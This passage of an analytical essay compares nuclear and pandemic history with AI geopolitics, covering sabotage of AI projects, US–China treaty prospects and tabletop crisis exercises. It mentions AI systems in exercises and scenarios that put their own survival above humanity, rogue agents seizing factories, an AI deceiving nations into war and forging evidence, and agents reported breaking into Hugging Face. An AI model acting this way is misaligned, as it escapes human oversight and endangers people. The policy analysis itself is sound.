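| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | About five years | Disputed; Iraq lost the reactor but began a more serious secret programme | None at the time |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | About six months | Apparently permanent | None |
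| Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet), about 2009–10 | About seven years | Estimates range from months to two years | Cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company, which American officials blamed on Iran |
| Iran, June 2025 | About 23 years | Early estimates ranged from months to two years | Missiles and drones against Israel, and missiles against an American base |

The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme is the best evidence that a worried government may let a rival's programme proceed. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that, according to Fuhrmann, his options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 he had an envoy sound out Khrushchev, who was not interested in joint action. By September 1964 President Johnson's advisers had decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested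 one the next month. The United States had overwhelming military superiority over a target with no nuclear weapons, but it held back partly because officials expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little. They might have decided differently about a weapon that could disarm the United States.

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in June 1981 led Iraq to a much more determined nuclear effort, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. The attack had looked like a complete success, and France refused to help Iraq's programme afterwards. But she wrote that Iraq had wanted to gain the know-how for a more suitable reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons in Osirak. She found that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability when the Gulf War interrupted its effort in 1991.

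The Stuxnet computer worm is the model for the quieter kind of sabotage in MAIM. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. For months the operators apparently thought their machines were just unreliable, so Iran had nobody to retaliate against. But the attackers had spent years tailoring the worm to one type of equipment. An agency that started work only when it saw an intelligence recursion would probably be too late, although an agency that planned ahead could break into a rival's data centres in advance and wait.

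### What the strikes on Iran achieved

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Iran had never fought a war with Israel or the United States. In 2024 Israel and Iran fired directly at each other for the first time. Fuhrmann and Kreps's assessment held until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's theory that past fighting makes an attack more likely.

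The bombing lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but it gave warning before it attacked an American base in Qatar, and that attack killed nobody. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed it was nearly two years.

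Just over eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) gives the alleged nuclear programme as the reason. If that was the main reason, the attackers were not confident that the delay from the first attack would last.

The strikes also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 Reuters reported that they had still not returned to any of the bombed sites and didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*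 (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing started. The agency's head called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacks could lead states to continue their nuclear programmes in secret and make outsiders falsely confident. The same could happen with AI. A company that lost its largest data centre would still have its researchers, its algorithms and probably copies of its models, as well as a strong reason to hide whatever it built next. The rival would have delayed the project by some months but would then see less of it. That might still be worthwhile if the window for action is only three months long, but it would be a poor basis for the stable, transparent relationship that Hendrycks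 and Khoja want.

Braut-Hegghammer also found that states have targeted programmes in their early stages, not those about to produce a bomb. Early attacks are easier because there is less to destroy and the target state has less expertise to rebuild it. MAIM's trigger, the intelligence recursion, comes near the end of an AI project, when an attack would be hardest. Moving the trigger earlier would make sabotage more effective but would mean attacking ordinary AI companies over a danger that few people could yet see.

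### When the target has nuclear weapons

The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers is based entirely on targets without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about attacks on these projects.

Fuhrmann found only a few cases in which anyone considered attacking the nuclear sites of a state that already had the bomb. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s. In 1981, Libya sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor, but neither was interested. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War. They missed by a long way, and Israel, under American pressure, did not retaliate. One failed attack is too little evidence to estimate how often such attacks happen or lead to war.

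The closest parallel to an AI race is the Soviet–Chinese border crisis of 1969. The two countries had fought that March, and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons while China had only a few. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked them, and border talks began in October. Even China's few weapons made an attack much more dangerous, though Soviet leaders had other reasons for caution, including the prospect of a long war with a huge country. Today the United States and China each have hundreds of nuclear weapons or more.

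Secret sabotage may be different. President Obama reportedly ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, after the country had tested three nuclear weapons. Many of its missiles then failed, though experts disagree about whether sabotage caused the failures. North Korea kept building missiles, and no war followed.

A government losing the AI race would probably interfere with the leader's programme, but it would be much more likely to hack it than to bomb it. *AI 2027* gets this roughly right, though it may be too optimistic about how easily governments could control sabotage. A developer whose training run failed might blame a rival for an accident or for something its own AI had done. A saboteur who corrupted a model without destroying it might also leave its owner with an AI that was even harder to trust.

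## Whether rivals cooperate after a shock

*AI 2040* assumes that a bad enough scare can produce a treaty between the United States and China, while *AI 2027* assumes that their rivalry prevents one until AIs negotiate it. Neither assumption fits the record of nuclear weapons and pandemics very well. Rivals have often signed agreements within a year of a shock, but usually minor ones. Agreements that limited what either side could build took much longer.

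### Ten years from Cuba to the first arms limits

The Cuban Missile Crisis ended on 28 October 1962. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a teletype link between their capitals, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Later agreements came more slowly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them, opened for signature in 1968, and the two superpowers did not limit their own arsenals until 1972.

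| Shock | Agreement | Months later | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 | A communications link |
| Cuba, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 | No tests in the air, in space or under water |
| Cuba, October 1962 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 68 | Countries without nuclear weapons must not acquire them |
| Cuba, October 1962 | First arms limits, May 1972 | 115 | Few missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers |
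| Chernobyl reactor accident, April 1986 | Early notification convention, September 1986 | 5 | Warn other countries of accidents that could affect them |
| SARS epidemic, March 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, May 2005 | 26 | Report possible international health emergencies to the WHO |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 64 | Prepare for pandemics and share vaccines, once in force |

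The Cuban missile crisis had less and less influence on the later dates. China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave both superpowers a new reason to stop the spread of the bomb. President Johnson proposed talks on arms limits in early 1967, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed them by more than a year.

The test ban shows how quickly rivals can reach an agreement when they have already spent years discussing the issues. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, but their governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. They already knew they couldn't agree on how many inspections it would take to catch underground tests, so they left those tests out. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

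The Cuban missile crisis also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more weapons, so that it would not have to back down again. Its stockpile grew from about 3,000 warheads to roughly 15,000 in the ten years before the first arms limits. Other scares, such as the standoff between Soviet and American tanks in Berlin in October 1961, led to no arms treaty.

The closest precedent for a sweeping deal, the Baruch Plan, had effectively failed by the end of 1946. The United States proposed it in June of that year, ten months after Hiroshima. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused to accept inspections and a freeze on its programme while the United States kept its bombs.

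Still, rivals can cooperate. American and Soviet diplomats drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together while Soviet weapons were killing American airmen over Vietnam. India and Pakistan came close to war in early 1987, and in December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, including after the Kargil war.

### Why the small agreements came first

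The early agreements did little to weaken either superpower relative to the other. The hotline did not reduce either side's weapons, the test ban let them keep testing underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained other countries.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to real limits only after two changes. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States, so a freeze would no longer lock in an American lead. Both sides also had satellites that could count missile launchers without inspectors on the ground. The 1972 freeze covered launchers because satellites could see them, but it did not cover warheads, and both sides responded by fitting more warheads to each missile.

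Better algorithms could undermine a limit on AI chips in the same way. NIPP (2026), a conservative American defence institute, goes further and argues that counting and capping don't suit AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the computing power, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. But two of those inputs are large, expensive and easy to count. The objection is much stronger against a treaty that tries to cap what models can do.

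Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly a precedent for Plan A, since the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. That seems generous, since the treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. He also compares the plan to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials worked together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. This is closer to what Plan A would need, but Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. An AI could unite Washington and Beijing in the same way only if both believed it was an enemy.

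### What countries shared in the pandemic

No country gains from the virus in a pandemic, so cooperation should be easier. Information about COVID-19 did cross borders quickly, but it was scientists rather than governments who shared the virus's genome. A Chinese team and an Australian colleague put it online on 11 January 2020. Laboratories abroad began designing tests and vaccines within days, and the first volunteer received an experimental American vaccine on 16 March. Chinese health officials had told laboratories not to publish without permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release.

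Governments were less willing to share goods. In early March, Germany and France blocked mask exports, even to other members of the European Union. By late April, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and territories that had banned or restricted exports of medical supplies or similar goods.

Governments also put their own people first with Covid-19 vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but didn't reach one billion until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had already bought most of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier had its factories, halted most exports for much of 2021 to vaccinate its own population. COVAX had delivered almost two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its deadline, and by then far fewer people wanted the vaccine.

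WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation and without the United States, which was leaving the organisation. They postponed the most contentious part, an annex under which countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous viruses, and manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic. The agreement can't open for signature until members adopt the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The target date for the annex was May 2026, so even if members had met it, countries would have started signing more than six years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

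The pandemic record suggests that countries will find it easier to exchange warnings about AI than to share chips or the wealth that AI produces. But an AI warning may be harder to send than a virus's genome, because a government that reports that its own model broke out of a test also tells its rival roughly what the model can do.

### The terms of the deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* starts with demanding measures, which Hamamoto (2026) describes in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029, the first year, the owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare their main purchases and sales. The first to do so are companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit). Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other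 is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

All new training stops during that year. Companies can go on running their existing models, while each side fits devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training new ones. Most other countries then join what becomes the Consortium. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- Slow down whenever safety requires it.
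- Publish almost all AI research, though not customers' conversations.
- Let companies in many countries catch up.
- Keep progress reversible, by relying on data centres that governments can switch off or destroy instead of algorithms that nobody can recall.

Capabilities rise until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and then pause until researchers can align something smarter.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a stricter proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep chips with more than the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s together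 outside a monitored site. The United States and China would lead the body overseeing the agreement. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this agreement does not yet exist, and they describe a staged path towards it, which fits the nuclear record better than an immediate stop.

Much of the equipment for checking compliance doesn't exist yet either. Friedman points out that *AI 2040* calls for declarations and new monitoring devices to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although the project's own assessment lists much of the core work as not started or behind schedule. The 1963 treaty could leave out tests that negotiators had no agreed way to check, but the training runs that are hardest to detect are the ones that matter for preventing superintelligence, so a deal would have to cover them.

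### How likely the deal is, and how long it might last

Five of the six people who wrote *AI 2040* estimated how likely something like each of its plans was to happen. According to Hamamoto, who read the supplement containing the figures, they gave Plan A a 3–15% chance and an almost unrestricted race a 25–50% chance. All five thought the race was the most likely outcome. Rodriguez and Cox report a more recent range of 5–20%. Kokotajlo had also revised his estimate, as he discusses on a podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

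According to Friedman, the project's analysis also gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 49% chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. Given the 3–15% chance of adoption, the chance that the deal both happens and lasts is only about 1.5–7%.

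Plan A can still be good advice despite its low odds. Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison of the plans, estimates that attempting it would give a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% for the race. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better. A deal that failed after eight years would still have delayed the race by eight years. The danger is that the race would then go faster, using all the chips built in the meantime, so the plan calls for governments to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

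The project's estimate of a 48% chance of failure looks a little pessimistic against a rough count of past arms-control agreements. Astral Codex Ten gives two precedents. The American–Russian START treaties held for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. More encouragingly, the 1972 treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted 31. Of six well-known limits (those two, the 1972 launcher freeze, the two main START treaties that took effect, and the Iran deal), four lasted longer than eleven years. But an AI treaty would be under much more strain, because missiles changed slowly and neither side expected to win the Cold War by cheating for a few months.

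### Is there a bargain that both sides could accept?

Friedman's main objection is that rivals can share a danger and still fail to agree on terms. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. thezvi reports a similar argument from other critics, that China would accept equality but not permanent inferiority, and concedes that finding terms acceptable to both would be difficult at best.

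An example with invented numbers shows how optimism can prevent a deal that would avoid disaster. Suppose both governments think a race has a 60% chance of ending in American dominance, a 10% chance of ending in Chinese dominance, and a 30% chance of ending in disaster for everyone. If each cares only about its share of future power, America should accept any safe deal that gives it more than 60%, and China any that gives it more than 10%. That leaves 30% to bargain over, which equals the chance of disaster that the deal would remove. Now suppose American leaders put their own chance of winning at 80%, while Chinese leaders put theirs at 35%. Together they would demand more than 115% of future power, so no division could satisfy both. The danger remains, but each side is too optimistic about winning to make the concessions needed to avoid it.

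Rivals would be more likely to cooperate if there were more evidence of danger, or if their leaders cared less about having everything. In *AI 2040* the United States gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. An American government would accept this split if it valued a secure third of an enormously richer world almost as much as the whole, but would refuse if it wanted as large a share as possible. thezvi relies on something like this when he argues that the gains are so large that the two sides may find a way to trade. He is right that many peace treaties looked impossible until people signed them, but many others looked impossible and were never signed.

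Chinese leaders may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, power plants and much else. As a confident rising power, China might not believe that being eight months behind could ruin it. The AI Futures Project replied that if China does catch up, Washington will want a deal more, because the country falling behind has more reason to want one. But both countries have to want a deal at the same time. The superpowers limited their missiles when they were roughly equal, and the Baruch Plan failed when one was far ahead, so a small and stable gap between America and China may offer the best chance. *AI 2040*, however, sets its deal when the American lead is large.

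NIPP is more suspicious and thinks China would gain by slowing everyone else while speeding up itself. It compares this to German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet behaviour under arms control. The Soviet Union did cheat, most seriously by running a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. That treaty had no inspections. The missile treaties that let each side check the other did much better. This record supports Plan A's emphasis on verification more than it supports giving up on treaties.

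### Who settles the arguments?

The same critique finds that Plan A lets each country destroy the other's data centres but gives them no procedure for trying to settle disputes first. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators think this is too dangerous, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He adds that governments can at least see a missile launch on radar, but would have to judge an AI danger by listening to experts who disagree.

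The AI Futures Project answered that it had debated how much structure to include, and that open research with improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation. Arms control offers some support for this. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission to discuss complaints about cheating, but it had no judge or tiebreaking vote. When the United States objected in 1983 to an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union took six years to admit the violation. The missile-defence treaty survived the dispute because one radar would not have decided a war, but a dispute over a dangerous training method would have to be settled much faster.

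Another difficulty is that a rising state can't guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger, so a declining one may prefer to act while it still can. The blog Bayesian Investor expresses hope that powerful AI could eventually enforce such promises, but predicts that the enforcement tools will be weak in the deal's early years.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have taken, or at least promised, the equivalent of the first step after the Cuban missile crisis. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese version of the same text says "AI". The American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than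 they are, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The promise came about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, faster than the eight months before the hotline. It isn't clear that the breach prompted it. The two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI the week before, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the summit also produced agreements on coal, tariffs and pandas.

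Neither leader accepted any limits. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI should stay under human control. In mid-November officials were still developing the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The hotline was working ten weeks after the superpowers agreed to it, but seven weeks after the summit these details of the AI channel were still unpublished.

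The two countries had made one earlier promise about AI, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* described the agreement as a small sign that worries about AI might make Beijing more willing to discuss its nuclear forces. But the agreement included no way to check whether either side was keeping to it.

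On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the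 UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | Are the US and China both in it? | Does it limit what anyone may build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September; channel under development in mid-November | Yes | No |
| Paris Call | Signed in November | No, neither | No |
| UN framework | Requested within a year | Not yet negotiated | Undecided |
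| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Both belong to the G20 | Undecided |

Governments have produced declarations and one promised hotline, but they have not yet agreed to a binding international limit on how powerful an AI may be. If such limits take as long as nuclear ones did, they would come in the 2030s, though they could come sooner if attitudes change quickly. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* noted in July that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for his hard line on China, had said a treaty was starting to look like an unavoidable option.

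Friedman thinks America and China should next take narrow steps, such as telling each other about large projects, allowing supervised visits to declared civilian data centres and using shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities. America might ease its export controls in return. The AI Futures Project has also moved towards a smaller first step. In *AI 2040* the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home, but Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too.

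President Kennedy's 1963 pledge not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere is a good precedent for showing restraint before a rival agrees to, though he gave up little by making it. He announced on 10 June that the United States would not carry out such tests as long as others didn't, and the test ban followed eight weeks later. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could go on testing underground. A president who slowed America's leading AI companies would give up far more, with no guarantee that China would follow.

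## What officials do in simulated AI crises

No government has yet faced an AI disaster on the scale of the scenarios, but hundreds of officials and experts have rehearsed one in tabletop exercises. A facilitator describes an invented crisis, and the players, each speaking for an official or an organisation, decide what to do. The facilitator then explains how the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and the players decide again. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 exercises its team ran, and uses what players did as evidence of how governments would behave.

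### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Adler describes a version in which about a dozen people sit round a table. One plays the US president, another his chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, and the AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice determine the AI's goals. Adler's roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity.

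The game assumes the scenario's technical forecast is right, so it can only show how people might react in that case. It also leaves out most of what slows real governments down. A player who announces an order doesn't have to wait for lawyers to draft it or for a company to comply.

The outcome seems to depend heavily on which government the organisers make unusually competent and worried about AI. In one run, they gave these traits to the US president, who led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, they gave them to China while everyone else behaved as the players expected, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer allies, so it could offer the Americans nothing they wanted more than victory. Even Brazil was afraid to back the Chinese proposal. That run began only about nine months before superintelligence, and a bolder Chinese player might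 have done better. But the two results fit the suspicion that a deal depends mostly on the US government.

### RAND's simulated security council

RAND publishes more detail about who played its "Day After AGI" games and what they argued about. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs, up from the 52 Girven had counted by October 2025. In the standard format, 10 to 16 people with no preparation spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, assuming that politics and diplomacy are much as they are today. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

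In *Two Moonshots*, a simulation that RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players often wanted to help American companies with money, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data, but they had no way to check the company's claim.

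Predd and colleagues also found that players disagreed about what to fear most. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This disagreement makes the Oversight Committee's narrow votes in *AI 2027* look less contrived.

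*Robot Insurgency* begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In the first half, the players' plans depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and the United States should pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues point out that a government can hardly mobilise against China and collaborate closely with it at the same time. Fear of another attack pushed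 players towards more aggressive measures.

The groups found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. All four groups also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government knew which ones to choose or could switch them off. In the second half every group wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous robots themselves.

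The game makes Joshua Clymer's scenario, in which an AI tricks the United States and China into fighting each other, look somewhat more plausible. The same players were ready to confront China or to work with it, depending on one intelligence finding. However, the players received that finding after a week, and everyone believed it. After real cyberattacks, governments have usually taken months to name the culprit, and an AI that could forge evidence might delay them further.

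All four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. This is encouraging, but four groups is a very small sample. Even if only 47% of such groups wanted to cooperate, there would be about a 5% chance that all four did (0.47⁴). Nobody played China, so we can't tell from the game whether Beijing would have agreed to cooperate.

Only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs were current or former US government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official among twelve players.

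The largest set of published results comes from a simulated biological crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' top priority was better surveillance for new diseases. They argued over whether AI had only made biological weapons easier to build or had changed the threat completely, whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them, and what should trigger retaliation. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the RAND report (2026), of the same title, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI was probably infeasible, and players put more effort into medical defences.

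This supports the expectation that governments would respond more readily to an epidemic than to a runaway AI, since the players had familiar tools for an epidemic. It also suggests that governments might deal with the epidemic but leave the AI that made it possible in use. RAND's series also includes a scenario called *Cyber Surprise* and covers economic disruption and geopolitical flashpoints.

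### Officials in Europe and Canada

In 2026 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France took part in simulated AI crises. RAND Europe designed the games with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials acted as the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an advanced model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

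*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials in the exercises spent time debating whether they had a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They also hesitated to act against the model's developer, because that meant admitting the government had backed the wrong company, and because the developer was their only source of information about how dangerous the model was. They couldn't agree on whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries, and international talks were too slow to help.

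Within weeks of the findings' publication on 1 July, outsiders depended on the developer in the same way in a real incident. They learned whose model had broken into Hugging Face only because OpenAI told them.

The Canadian exercise was more of a discussion than a game. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day to consider five possible futures for AI by 2030, from a stall in progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists recommendations that came up there, including stopping anyone in the world from building AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

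That goes much further than the measures RAND's players usually discussed. But the workshop participants were saying what governments should do, and unlike RAND's players, they didn't have to explain the drawbacks to a fictional president. The Canadian meeting is therefore weak evidence of how the Canadian government would behave in an emergency, though it does show that the idea of a halt had reached people close to government by early 2025.

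### What pandemic exercises got right

Governments and researchers ran repeated pandemic exercises before 2020, so we can compare what happened in them with what happened during COVID-19. Four of the best-known exercises took place in the three and a half years or so before the pandemic.

| Exercise | Invented pandemic | What it anticipated | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Cygnus, Britain, October 2016 | Severe influenza, seven weeks after it reached Britain | Overwhelmed care homes and local services | A national lockdown |
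| Clade X, Washington, May 2018 | An engineered virus that kills 150 million people in 20 months | The importance of making vaccines in months | That scientists would manage it |
| Crimson Contagion, United States, January to August 2019 | Influenza from China that kills 586,000 Americans | Mask shortages and confusion over who was in charge | Stay-at-home orders across most of the country |
| Event 201, New York, October 2019 | A new coronavirus that kills 65 million people in 18 months | Economic damage and misinformation | A vaccine within a year |

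The pandemic exercises were very good at finding weaknesses. After Crimson Contagion, American officials wrote that federal agencies didn't know which of them was in charge and that the country couldn't make enough masks. In March 2020, the White House moved leadership of the COVID-19 response from the health department to the emergency management agency, while states competed for masks. Cygnus had shown that care homes would struggle to take patients discharged from hospitals. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test.

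Pandemic exercises predicted leaders' decisions poorly. Cygnus involved about 950 people, including ministers, but didn't include the option of ordering the whole country to stay at home. Event 201's organisers recommended keeping travel and trade going in a severe pandemic, but within six months nearly every country had restricted travel. Players mostly chose from measures already in the plans, and in 2020 governments went well beyond those plans.

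The exercises were also too pessimistic about vaccines. Under Event 201's rules, no vaccine could be ready in the first year, and the players in Clade X still had none after 20 months. In the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain began vaccinating people on 8 December 2020, less than a year after Wuhan first publicly reported the outbreak. Designers need the crisis to last through the exercise, so they have a reason to leave out anything that might end it early.

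Governments also didn't always fix the weaknesses that exercises found. The Covid Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus by June 2020, partly because they had moved staff to prepare for Brexit. The draft report on Crimson Contagion was finished in October 2019, which left almost no time to act on it before the pandemic.

If AI exercises are like these, we should take the players' complaints more seriously than their choices. The players are probably right that governments can't quickly identify a rogue AI, check a company's claims or shut down selected machines. Few of them proposed a national halt to AI development, but that is weak evidence that a frightened president wouldn't order one.

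Players in *Two Moonshots* who wanted an aggressive response recognised that it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. The Commerce Department went further than the games in June 2026, when it actually bypassed those procedures to issue its order to Anthropic. Its officials acted without waiting for better information, which RAND's players had kept asking for.

Governments have been slower to make the preparations that players asked for. All four groups in *Robot Insurgency*, who played in the spring and early summer of 2025, wanted a private channel to China for warnings about rogue AI. The two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

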